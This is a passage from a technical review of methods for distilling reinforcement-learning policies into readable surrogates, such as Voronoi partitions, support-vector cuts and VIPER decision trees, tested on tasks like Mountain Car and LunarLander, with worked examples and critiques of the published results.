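BipedalWalker is the only task on which the critic version also scores higher, by 31 points, or about three standard errors. Adding regions evidently doesn't help by itself, since the random variant has three times as many and does worse. This may be because the recordings are fixed, so more regions leave fewer states for fitting the 100 numbers in each sub-policy. But neither variant comes near the teacher's score. A robot that falls halfway along the course scores about 250 points less than one that finishes, so an average shortfall of 87 points would correspond to one such fall in every three episodes.

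The control with random placement does not show where the saving in regions comes from. If it picks codewords at random from the recordings, it lacks both the clustering and the critic. Clustering alone might save regions, because a codeword in the middle of a group of distant states covers more of them than one picked at random from its edge. Separating the two effects would require running k-means on candidates that the critic has not ranked. It would also be useful to stop random placement at the same number of regions, for example 56 on LunarLander, and measure how much return it loses. Deproost and colleagues report neither comparison.

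Even the smaller partitions are large on the harder tasks. The formulas and codewords together contain about 29 numbers in the average Mountain Car surrogate, about 1,450 in the LunarLander surrogate and about 14,500 in the BipedalWalker surrogate. The BipedalWalker surrogate still falls over, although it contains more than a fifth as many numbers as the pole-balancing network described in the first section, which has 67,000 weights.

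### A car and three formulas

Mountain Car shows the method at its most readable. With a minimum distance of 0.3 instead of the 0.1 behind the table, one run found only three regions:

| Codeword (x, v) | Force |
|---|---|
| (−0.880, 0.002) | F = −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| (−0.573, 0.000) | F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| (−0.175, 0.044) | F = 1.000 |

The published table gives the position of the last codeword as −175, an obvious misprint. The codewords differ mainly in position, so the regions lie side by side along the track, with borders near −0.73 and −0.38. The three regions correspond to the left slope, the valley floor and the right slope.

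Gymnasium starts the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4. At −0.5, the valley formula gives 0.923 − 1.567 = −0.644, a push to the left. Repeating the calculation with the simulator's equations takes the car through all three regions:

| Steps taken | Position | Velocity | Region | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0 | valley floor | −0.64 |
| 10 | −0.569 | −0.013 | valley floor | −1 |
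| 20 | −0.741 | −0.019 | left slope | −0.58 |
| 24 | −0.807 | −0.014 | left slope | 0.16 |
| 29 | −0.841 | −0.001 | left slope | 0.86 |
| 38 | −0.700 | 0.028 | valley floor | 0.83 |
| 47 | −0.363 | 0.042 | right slope | 1 |
| 70 | 0.470 | 0.034 | past the goal | – |

The car backs up the left slope, turns around near −0.84 and reaches the goal after 70 steps with a return of about 94, as good as the teacher's average.

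The valley formula applies twice. It first pushes the car left and later pushes it right because its velocity term rises from −0.5 after ten steps to 1.1 after 38. The velocity weights matter here, whereas they hardly mattered in the 32-region surrogate of 2025, where the force changed direction mostly because the car crossed into another region. A reader can also put this policy into words: on the valley floor, it pushes left unless the car is already moving right at more than about 0.01 to 0.02; on the left slope, it eases off and then pushes right; and on the right slope, it uses full throttle. The weights still need careful reading. Deproost and colleagues write that the velocity weight increases when the car enters the left region, but in their table it falls from 39.9 to 30.0.

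They suggest that a user can test new starting conditions with such formulas. For example, we can calculate that the valley formula gives a force of −0.437 for a car at rest at −0.612. In each step, the engine then takes 0.00066 off the velocity and the slope adds 0.00066 back, so the car stands still. The balance is unstable, and any small push grows into a swing. But a car that starts at −0.6, the left end of the permitted range, is close enough to this point to be slow. In its first step it gains about a tenth of the speed it would gain from −0.5, then it makes a small extra swing, and it needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the goal. A user could hardly find this by inspecting the network's weights. However, this result applies to the surrogate, and the user would have to query the teacher to find out whether the car is also slow there under the teacher.

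### Low value and lost value

The critic's prediction Q(s, g(s)) can be low because the formula's action is bad or because the state is bad whatever the agent does. Many states in Mountain Car have low value whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a state 70 steps from the goal is worth at most 100 × 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50, while a state five steps away can be worth up to 96. Ranking by raw value therefore tends to put the valley floor below the right slope, regardless of how well the formulas fit.

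The same effect makes the larger partitions harder to interpret. On LunarLander, the codewords cluster around the height at which the lander starts its descent and around ground level. Deproost and colleagues interpret small, crowded regions as a sign of complex teacher behaviour. That is plausible near the ground, where the lander has to avoid a crash. At the starting height, the reward for landing is still far off, so discounting alone could lower the values and cause the method to add codewords there.

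A short calculation shows which quantity the ranking ought to use. Let the surrogate start in s₀, pass through s₁, s₂ and so on, and collect rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. V and Q are the teacher's. By the definition of Q, on average over the possible next states,

Q(sₜ, g(sₜ)) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

The value that the surrogate loses at step t by not acting as the teacher would is therefore, on average,

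V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, g(sₜ)) = V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁)

Now multiply each of these losses by γᵗ and add them up. The term −γV(s₁) from the first step cancels the term γV(s₁) from the second, and so on to the end of the episode. What remains is V(s₀), the teacher's expected return, minus the discounted rewards that the surrogate collects:

teacher's return − surrogate's return = average of Σₜ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, g(sₜ))]

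This is the performance difference identity. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves it for values rescaled by 1 − γ, and *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives it for ordinary values. It holds exactly for any two policies. Suppose the teacher's value at the start is 100, there is no discounting, and reward comes only at the end. The surrogate's first action leads to a state where the teacher's value is 97, and its second leads to one where it is 92, after which the surrogate acts exactly like the teacher. The losses are 3 and 5, so the surrogate's value at the start is 92, which is 8 less than the teacher's.

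The sum has no term for low Q by itself. Suppose the sub-policy's action gets 40 in a state worth 100 and 4 in a state worth 5. The first state loses 60 and the second loses 1, so a new region should go to the first. Ranking by raw Q places the new codeword at the second, because 4 is less than 40. This criticism rests on the identity alone. Deproost and colleagues compared their ranking only with random placement, so their results don't show how often it puts a region in the wrong place or how many regions a better ranking would save.

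Subtracting V would require no further access, because the recordings contain the teacher's action in every state and the critic's value for that action is an estimate of V(s). Related methods already use some reference point. Deproost and colleagues divide by V(s) in their support vector method, and VIPER, a method for training decision trees, weights states by a gap between V and Q. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, weight by profit relative to a simple baseline controller, because in some states every controller loses money.

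The flaw is probably worst in the early rounds. The method places its first codewords when a single region spans the whole state space and V varies most. Inside a small region, all states may be worth about the same, and then ranking by Q gives the same order as ranking by V − Q.

The identity also counts only the states that the surrogate visits, whereas the critic-driven method checks only states from the teacher's recordings. If a slightly wrong step tips the walking robot into a posture the teacher never reached, the robot may lose most of its return there, and the method will have no candidate state with which to detect the loss. This could account for part of the shortfall on BipedalWalker. Running the surrogate for some episodes and adding the states it visits to the candidates, as DAgger does for training, would address the problem but require access to the environment.

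Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, bound the loss without running the surrogate. They average Q − V over the teacher's states and subtract a penalty, which is the squared difference between the two policies multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³). This factor is about 495,000 when γ = 0.99. If no reward exceeds 1, returns at that γ cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the policies are nearly identical. In practice, they replace the factor with a weight they set by hand.

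Their experiments are still useful because they compare distillation with and without value. They fitted a single linear model per task to recorded episodes, rewarding it both for choosing actions with high Q − V and for staying close to the teacher. One task was to balance a pendulum with 100 discrete actions, arranged so that several apply nearly the same force. Errors compound quickly in this task, and adding the value term raised the mean return and reduced its spread. In a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, plain imitation was enough. Similarly, Deproost and colleagues found that the critic improved the return on BipedalWalker, where one mistake can end in a fall, but not on Mountain Car.

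The losses in the identity can also be negative. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives the version for an optimal reference policy, where losses are never negative. The LunarLander teacher is far from optimal, so some of a sub-policy's departures from it may yield a higher return than the teacher's actions. Ranking by V − Q would leave those departures uncorrected, although they make the surrogate a less accurate description of the teacher.

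### Is it still a black box?

The method gives the critic a state and an action and gets a number back, so nobody has to read the weights of either network. The critic only influences where the borders lie, and the formulas still imitate the teacher's actions. Anyone who can query the teacher can therefore check the finished surrogate without the critic, by comparing the surrogate's actions with the teacher's. A wrong critic would probably lead to a wasteful partition, and this comparison would expose any serious misfit.

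But people who receive only the finished controller usually can't produce the explanation, because they don't have the critic. Some popular training algorithms, such as PPO, learn V but not Q, so even the developer lacks the right kind of critic for those policies. The approach therefore best suits people who trained the policy themselves. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, an earlier paper by Coppens, Steckelmacher, Nowé and colleagues, also relies on access to training. It uses the information that training produces beyond the policy itself to distil the policy into rules.

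The quality of the critic also matters. TD3 adds noise to the actions when it trains its critics, so that similar actions get similar values (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). This makes the critic's predictions steadier for sub-policies that act almost like the teacher, but it may also blur sharp differences, such as the one between a step that just clears the edge of the pit and a step that ends inside it.

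Without the teacher's critic, an analyst could try to fit a new one from logged returns. If the log includes rewards, the discounted sum of rewards from each step to the end of the episode is a sample of Q for the recorded state and action, and a regression on these samples gives a function of both. But a deterministic teacher always takes the same action in the same state, so the samples only measure V, the value of the teacher's own actions. The method needs the value of the sub-policy's action, and the log may not contain any similar action in nearby states. For example, a SimpleGoal teacher that always avoids the pit leaves no record of a fall, so a critic fitted to its episodes could give a step into the pit an ordinary value.

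*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general problem of learning from logs, in which a critic may assign high values to actions that the data do not support. The problem gets worse if the critic's training target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, because this selects overestimates and spreads them to other states. Fitting the critic to the teacher's actual returns avoids the spreading, but the data still lack the actions the teacher did not take. Overestimates are the harmful errors for the splitting rule because they move a bad action out of the bottom of the ranking, so the region is not split. Recordings in which the teacher's actions include some random noise would help, if the analyst can get them.

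Rollouts are more reliable than the critic. To estimate Q(s, a), the analyst puts the agent in state s, applies a once, lets the teacher finish the episode and adds up the rewards. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) introduces AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger that gathers its training data in much this way: it interrupts an episode at a random moment, tries an action and records how well the expert does from there. Mountain Car is deterministic, so with a deterministic teacher a single rollout gives the exact value. In tasks with randomness, the analyst has to average several rollouts.

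Using rollouts instead of the critic requires a teacher that the analyst can run and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Kakade and Langford point out that the ability to restart is a much stronger assumption than experience from one unbroken trajectory, though weaker than full knowledge of how the environment works. Restarting is easy in the four simulated tasks in these experiments. On a physical robot, it would mean repeatedly returning the machine to the same posture and then trying actions that may make it fall.

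## Support vector partitioning: replacing cells with straight cuts

The critic-driven method of the previous section reduced the number of regions, but their borders are hard to describe, and Deproost and colleagues concede that they may be too complex to give any insight. In May 2026, Deproost, Asadi and Nowé published an alternative that keeps the linear formulas and the teacher's critic but replaces the codewords with straight cuts through the state space, which decide whether a formula applies.

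*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* had already used such cuts to distil agents from recorded states and actions alone. Support vector partitioning is new in using the critic to determine which states each cut should separate.

### Finding a cut

A straight cut tests a weighted sum of the features:

f(s) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + b

States with f(s) ≥ 0 lie on one side of the border, and all others lie on the other. The border is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three.

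A linear support vector machine (SVM) learns the weights from states that each have one of two labels. If several cuts separate the labels, it picks the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip around the cut. Suppose states have a single feature, with failing states at 0.2 and 0.3 and good states at 0.7 and 0.9. The SVM cuts at 0.5, halfway between 0.3 and 0.7, the closest states with different labels. These two states are the support vectors, and moving the state at 0.9 further away would not change the cut. If we scale f to equal −1 and 1 at the edges of the strip, then f(s) = 5s − 2.5 and the margin's width is 2/‖w‖ = 0.4.

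Real labels usually overlap. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the technique to data that no cut can separate without errors. The SVM then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

where ξᵢ measures how far state i falls short of its own edge of the strip, and C sets the price of such violations. An extra good state at 0.25 would have f = −1.25 instead of at least 1, so keeping the cut at 0.5 would cost 2.25C.

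Cortes and Vapnik's general version first transforms the inputs into a space with many more dimensions, which can produce curved borders. The linear version skips this step, so each weight still applies to one feature of the state.

### Use this formula, or go deeper

The method first fits one linear formula g to all the recorded states and actions. For each state, it divides the critic's value for the formula's action, Q(s, g(s)), by the teacher's value V(s). If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the state gets the label 1 (good enough), and otherwise 0. An SVM then learns a cut between the two labels. The method repeats these steps on the states labelled 0, with a new formula at each level, until it reaches a maximum depth.

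In Deproost and colleagues' pseudocode, each level has only one successor, so the surrogate they call hierarchical is a chain of tests. Each test either selects the current formula or sends the state to the next level.

An invented lander example shows how the chain works. The lander has height y and vertical speed v, which is negative when it falls. The output is the main engine setting.

| Level | Use this formula if | Engine setting |
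|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5y + v + 0.6 ≥ 0 | −0.3y − 0.5v − 0.2 |
| 2 | y + 0.2v − 0.3 ≥ 0 | −0.2y − 0.7v − 0.1 |
| 3 | always | −0.4y − 0.9v + 0.1 |

Suppose a lander is at y = 0.3 and falling at v = −0.9. The sum at level 1 is 0.15 − 0.9 + 0.6 = −0.15, so the state passes to level 2. The sum there is 0.3 − 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.18, so the state passes to level 3, where the formula gives an engine setting of −0.12 + 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.79. In Gymnasium's simulator, settings from 0 to 1 correspond to 50% to 100% of full thrust, so the engine fires at about 90%. The level 1 formula would have given 0.16, or 58% of full thrust.

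A lander that isn't falling too fast for its height uses the gentlest formula. One that is falling too fast uses a stronger formula when it is high up and the strongest near the ground. The row for level 3 doesn't include its condition, so a reader has to infer it from the failure of the two conditions above it, or of nine conditions for the tenth formula in a chain.

During training, the pseudocode passes states to the next formula according to their labels, but the finished surrogate routes them by the SVM's cut, which misclassifies some of them. Suppose 700 of 1,000 states are good and 300 fail, and the cut puts 50 good states and 260 failing ones on the deeper side. The next formula trains on all 300 failing states. In use, it also has to handle the 50 good states, which were not in its training data, while 40 failing states keep a formula that the critic has already rejected. Passing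 on every state on the deeper side of the cut would make training match use.

A more basic difficulty is that the failing states may not all lie on one side of a straight cut. For the earlier teacher whose action is |s| for s between −1 and 1, the best single line is flat at ½. If we accept errors of up to 0.25, this line is good enough in two separate bands, from −0.75 to −0.25 and from 0.25 to 0.75. No single cut correctly separates more than 62.5% of the states into passing and failing. The best line through the failing states is again flat at ½, so they all fail again, however many levels we add. A cut at zero with a new line on each side would have solved the problem at once.

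Recorded data are rarely this symmetrical, so a real chain will usually make some progress. But the example shows a weakness in the labels, which mark where the old formula fails without showing where two new formulas would succeed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues avoid this by fitting formulas on both sides of each candidate cut before choosing a cut.

### A ratio that fails below zero

Dividing Q by V corrects one fault of the critic-driven Voronoi method, which ranks states by Q alone and so cannot distinguish poor situations from poor actions. But the ratio works as intended only if V is positive.

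Suppose the threshold is 0.95. If V = 100, an action passes when its Q exceeds 95, so the formula may lose up to 5 points. If V = −10, Q/V > 0.95 means Q < −9.5, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. An action with Q = −20 has a ratio of 2 and passes, although it is expected to lose 10 points more than the teacher's action. An action with Q = −9 is better than the teacher's, but its ratio is 0.9, so it fails.

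The difference V − Q doesn't have this problem. The following table compares the two criteria, with an arbitrary limit of 2 points for the difference:

| V | Q | Q/V | Ratio above 0.95? | V − Q | Difference at most 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 0.97 | pass | 3 | fail |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | fail | 1 | pass |
| −10 | −9 | 0.90 | fail | −1 | pass |
| −10 | −20 | 2.00 | pass | 10 | fail |

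In the first two rows, the criteria give different results even though all values are positive, because the ratio allows larger losses in more valuable states. The difference also fits the performance difference identity, which sums losses of this kind to get the surrogate's shortfall. Because the losses accumulate over hundreds of steps, a practical limit would have to be much smaller than 2.

This criticism is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment. Deproost and colleagues don't report how often V is negative in their recordings, but it can be in LunarLander, for example just before a crash. A wrong label would do the most harm when the lander is in trouble but the right action could still save it.

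For imitation, the threshold has to be below 1. A TD3 teacher is deterministic, so a perfect copy of it has a ratio of exactly 1, and the ratio has to exceed the threshold. Wherever V is positive, a threshold of 1 would therefore reject the perfect copy and accept only actions that the critic rates above the teacher's. Deproost and colleagues, however, write that a value of 1 stands for average behaviour and that higher values set a higher standard. The paper doesn't give the value used in the experiment.

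### Ten formulas for a lander

The only experiment used the continuous version of LunarLander. Deproost and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of a TD3 teacher and ran the distillation 20 times.

| Policy | Mean return | Sub-policies |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 161.8 ± 8.3 | – |
| Critic-driven Voronoi | 154.8 ± 24.9 | 55.9 |
| Support vector | 166.3 ± 31.1 | 10 |

They describe this as a gain of 7.4% over the Voronoi method and 2.8% over the teacher, with 82.1% fewer sub-policies.

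The gains in return are too small to be evidence of an improvement. If the numbers after ± are standard deviations across 20 runs, the 11.5-point lead over the Voronoi method is about 1.3 standard errors and the 4.5-point lead over the teacher is about 0.6, so chance could easily produce either. The spread across runs matters more to someone who distils a policy only once. If returns are normally distributed, about one surrogate in six scores below 135.

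The comparison also mixes two studies. The figures for the teacher and the Voronoi method, including the spreads, exactly match those in the critic-driven paper, and Deproost and colleagues used only 100 episodes per run in that study. The support vector method therefore had ten times as much data. This may account for some of its return, because more episodes contain more of the rare situations where a lander gets into difficulty. The newer table also omits the random Voronoi variant, which scored within a point of the teacher.

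The smaller number of sub-policies is the more interesting result. Extra data probably don't explain it, because more recordings would cover more of the state space and, if anything, give the Voronoi method more places to put codewords. But the number 10 has no spread, so it was most likely the maximum depth the researchers set, and the 56 Voronoi regions followed largely from a minimum distance they also chose by hand. Nobody has reported how well the Voronoi method lands with ten regions. A fair test would give both methods the same recordings and the same number of formulas.

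The experiment supports the claim that ten linear formulas and straight cuts can control the lander about as well as this teacher does. This is useful, but the teacher falls short of the 200 points that count as a solution, and a stronger one may be harder to copy. The experiment also measured only return, not how often the ten formulas choose the teacher's actions.

### Reading a weighted sum

Straight cuts are less of a departure from Voronoi cells than they seem. The critic-driven method uses ordinary straight-line distance, and a state s is at least as close to codeword c₁ as to c₂ if

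2(c₂ − c₁) · s ≤ ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²

The left side is a weighted sum of the features, so every border between two cells is also a straight cut. But a reader has fewer cuts to consider with a chain of formulas. A chain of ten has nine cuts and about 260 numbers in all, while a single cell among 56 can have up to 55 borders, and the full set of cells takes 1,450 numbers. An SVM can also tilt a cut in any direction, whereas a Voronoi border always runs halfway between two codewords, at right angles to the line that joins them.

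A weighted sum can be easier to understand than its separate features. In the invented example, 0.5y + v compares the lander's speed with its height, which is more useful for deciding when to brake than either number alone. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) gives a practical example, since bridge engineers already combine the condition of a bridge's parts into a health index and act when it crosses a threshold. A cut on a weighted sum has the same form.

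LunarLander's eight features don't combine so naturally. A cut may add horizontal position to angular velocity, which gives a quantity with no everyday name. The units are also inconsistent, according to Gymnasium. One unit of horizontal position in the state stands for ten units of distance in the simulator, while the angle is in radians, so a reader can't compare their weights directly. The units also affect the cut itself, because the SVM measures its margin as a distance, and Deproost and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features. The two binary leg sensors are easier to interpret, because a leg touching the ground shifts the threshold for the other features by a fixed amount.

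Deproost and colleagues show the simpler borders in a plot of horizontal position against height, with the other six features set to zero. The plot is much tidier than the Voronoi version, but it covers only states in which the lander is upright and motionless in mid-air. At another speed or angle, the same cuts would cross the plot in different places.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues show how a person might read such a border. One of their surrogates for Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links that swims through a fluid, has a single cut on five features. From the two largest weights, 0.7 for the angle of the second joint and −0.6 for a sideways velocity of the tip, they conclude that the region contains states in which the swimmer is folded and moving slowly upwards. Summarising a border by its largest weights is a sensible shortcut, but a reader who does so can easily miss that this description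 leaves out half of the folded states. A swimmer that bends equally far the other way has a low joint angle and tends to land on the opposite side of the cut, together with the straight ones. A single cut can separate left from right but not bent from straight, for the same reason that it failed with |s|.

Deproost and colleagues ran no user study, so there is no direct evidence on whether people find the cuts easier than the cells. The nearest evidence comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018). *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first two, participants also had to guess what the model would predict. Some saw the weights of a two-feature model, some saw those of an eight-feature model, and others saw no weights. People who saw two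 weights guessed well, but those who saw eight did worse than the other groups, including people who saw none. The researchers attribute this to information overload.

These participants were members of the public, and judging which side of a cut a state falls on is easier than estimating a price. A control engineer with a calculator would do better. But the lander also has eight features, and for a state that reaches the last formula, the engineer has to work out nine such sums before reading the formula itself.

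## Decision trees with one action in each leaf

A decision tree also divides the state space with straight cuts, but each cut tests a single feature, so a reader never has to interpret a weighted sum. The simplest kind has one fixed action in each leaf.

### From tests to boxes

The rule for the direction of the force in Mountain Car, from the section on Voronoi State Partitioning, is already a small tree:

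| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the velocity above 0? | push right | go to test 2 |
| 2. Is the position below −0.77? | push right | push left |

The tree has three leaves, and each is a rectangle in the plane of position and velocity. The car pushes left in the rectangle where the velocity is at most 0 and the position is at least −0.77. With more features, the rectangles become boxes. Each test on the path to a leaf sets an upper or lower bound on one feature, and features not tested on that path can take any value. A box can therefore be described without referring to its neighbours, unlike a Voronoi cell. Some papers measure a tree's size in leaves and others in nodes. A tree with K leaves has K − 1 tests, and so 2K − 1 nodes.

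Most researchers fit trees with CART, an algorithm from 1984. It starts with all the recorded states in one box, tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the split that makes the actions on each side most uniform. It then repeats this inside each new box until all the actions in a box agree or the tree reaches a size limit. A common measure of disagreement is the Gini impurity,

1 − Σₖ pₖ²

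where pₖ is the share of states in the box with action k. It is 0 if all the actions agree and 0.375 if three states out of four have the same action. For continuous actions, CART minimises the squared distance from the mean action instead, and the leaf holds that mean.

CART chooses each split without considering the ones that follow, so it can miss a split that helps only in combination with a later one. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, as Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) note in *dtControl 2+ε*, and practical tools use this kind of step-by-step search instead.

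### Why recordings of good behaviour are not enough

A tree fitted only to the teacher's recordings can make the compounding errors described in the first section. Ross and colleagues observed such errors in a racing game in which the track floats in space and a kart can fall off. A human drove, and a linear controller learned to steer from the screen image. Recording more of the human's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, where the human labels the states that the controller reaches, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so an imitator often stayed stuck when it ended up directly against one.

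Trees hide this problem. The boxes cover the whole state space, including parts with no recorded states, and a printed tree shows an action for those parts just as it does for the rest.

### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which combines DAgger with the teacher's critic. VIPER is still the usual reference point for tree distillation.

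VIPER collects labelled states as DAgger does, with the teacher playing in the first round and the latest tree in every later one. From all the states collected so far it draws a new training set, in which the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In each round, VIPER samples states with probability proportional to the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action once. CART fits a tree to the sample, and after the last round VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

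Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with the performance difference identity (see the section on the critic-driven method), which adds up the return lost at each step. In their corridor example, the teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of T. An imitator that always walks left disagrees with the teacher in only one state, but it misses the turn and gets nothing. An imitator that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet reaches a reward only slightly smaller than T at the other end. Counting disagreements would therefore rank the first imitator higher, even though it loses more return.

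The second imitator also describes the teacher very badly, so VIPER's weighting is more useful for getting a good small controller than for explaining the teacher.

A smaller example shows how the weights change a tree. An agent moves along a line from 0 to 1, with a pit at the left end and rewards at 0.2 and 1. The recording contains five states:

| Position | Teacher's action | Return lost by the worst action |
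|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | 10 |
| 0.3 | left | 2 |
| 0.5 | left | 2 |
| 0.7 | right | 1 |
| 0.9 | right | 1 |

At 0.1 a step to the left ends in the pit, whereas in the other states the wrong direction mostly wastes time. Suppose the tree may have only one split. CART computes the average impurity of the two sides for each possible threshold:

| Threshold | Impurity without weights | Impurity with weights |
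|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | **0.17** |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | **0.27** | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Without weights, the best threshold is 0.6. The three states below it have an impurity of 4/9 and the two above it have 0, which gives an average of (3 × 4/9) / 5 ≈ 0.27. The tree chooses left below 0.6 and right above it. This matches the teacher in four of the five states, but at 0.1 it chooses left, which leads into the pit.

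With weights, the state at 0.1 makes up 10/16 of the total, and the best threshold is 0.2. This tree moves right in states below 0.2 and left in states above it. It matches the teacher in three states instead of four, so fidelity falls from 80% to 60%. But its two errors lose only 1 point each, while the other tree's single error loses 10. A tree with two splits could copy all five actions, with or without weights. The weights matter when the tree is too small to copy everything, which is usually the case if people are supposed to read it.

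The formula uses the worst action because CART treats all wrong actions alike. The resulting weight can overstate how much a mistake matters. If three actions have Q values of 100, 99 and 0, the state gets a weight of 100, and CART may use splits to separate the first two actions even though confusing them loses only 1 point.

VIPER needs a teacher that answers queries, an environment in which the tree can act, and a Q value for every action. If the teacher has no critic that provides these values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to each action. In one family of training methods, which rewards randomness, differences between these logarithms equal differences in Q. For other teachers, the differences measure how strongly the policy prefers one action to another, which may not match how much the return depends on the choice. Continuous actions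 are also difficult, because the worst action can't be picked from a finite list.

### What the weights achieved

The main test was the Atari game Pong. The teacher was a network that worked from the screen image and always won 21–0, while the trees received positions and speeds as numbers. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with plain DAgger |
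|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods need many more nodes to raise the score from 20 to 21, six times as many in VIPER's case. On a version of the pole-balancing task, a tree with a single test got a perfect score. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a tree reached a return of 4,014 compared with the teacher's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

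In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison on the original Pong and found that trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest several reasons, including a poorly estimated Q and their trees' ability to test differences between features. Their formula for the weights also differs, because it subtracts the worst Q from the average Q over the actions, not from V. So the tenfold reduction in size may depend on the details of one experiment.

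VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which searches directly for the best tree of a given size. But Kinská and colleagues report that this search does not scale to trees more than three tests deep.

### Proving things about a tree

Bastani and colleagues were more interested in proving properties of a policy than in making it readable. A tree is a finite list of boxes with a constant action in each, which makes it much easier for a computer to settle questions about the tree's behaviour.

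One such question is how far a state can shift before the action changes. For a tree, a program can measure the distance from the state to every box with a different action and take the smallest. In the small Mountain Car tree, a car at position −0.5 and velocity −0.01 pushes left. The nearest box where it pushes right begins at velocity 0, so the action stays the same if no feature changes by more than 0.01. This calculation took under three seconds for each of five states with the 769-node Pong tree. On a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of those states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

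It is harder to prove that a controller can never lose. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off the walls and a paddle guards the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. The tree can never lose if a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. Because the ball moves in straight lines and the paddle's action is constant in each box, this condition can be written as a long combination of linear inequalities, which a standard solver can check.

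The solver found a counterexample. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The researchers located the part of the state space where the tree acted badly and added one test at the top of the tree to override its actions there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not fail on this counterexample, and nobody knows whether it fails on others. The proof covers only the tree, which is enough if the tree replaces the network as the controller. If the network stays in use and the tree only explains it, someone has to show separately that the property also holds for the network.

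### A team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry properties over in this way. In their main experiment, five simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other short messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. The researchers used CART to fit a tree to each drone's own neural policy from 1,000 episodes.

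At a depth of 15 tests, each tree has about 1,800 leaves and chooses the network's action in 97.9% of held-out states. Fidelity was only 78.2% when the inputs were the drones' raw observations. The researchers raised it by designing 50 input features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the messages received and the time remaining. Deeper trees with about 4,200 leaves did only slightly better, at 98.3%.

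A model checker, a program that computes how likely an event is in a given model, then tested 18 properties. The trees satisfied 16 of them, including all five safety limits. The computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

Two of the other results contradict each other. One property requires at least a 70% probability that the drones capture at least three targets, and another requires at least a 50% probability that they capture all targets within 200 steps. There are only three targets and the limit is 200 steps, so these are the same event. Yet the trees passed the 70% test and failed the 50% test with a probability of 43.8%. At least one definition or figure must be wrong. The safety results don't depend on these two properties.

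Farooq and Iqbal also derived an upper limit on the network's probability of a bad event: the tree's probability plus the disagreement rate times the number of steps. With a disagreement rate of 0.021 and 200 steps, the added term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit is useless here, as they acknowledge. They therefore ran the neural policies for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. The probabilities of the three safety properties in their published comparison differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between trees and networks, while the probability of capturing all targets differed by 4.4 points.

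The evidence about the networks thus comes from simulation, which needs no trees. The model checker examined a model with some random actions and estimates of how neighbouring drones behave, rather than the exact trees. The trees still make it possible to look for the causes of a result. For example, most disagreements between tree and network occurred where several drones were close together and exchanged many messages, and few occurred when drones were about to collide.

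### Returns in 2026

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, give a recent overview of how well trees perform. They took trained networks for ten tasks from a public collection and distilled each into a tree with at most 1,024 leaves. These are eight of the results:

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
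| Mountain Car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
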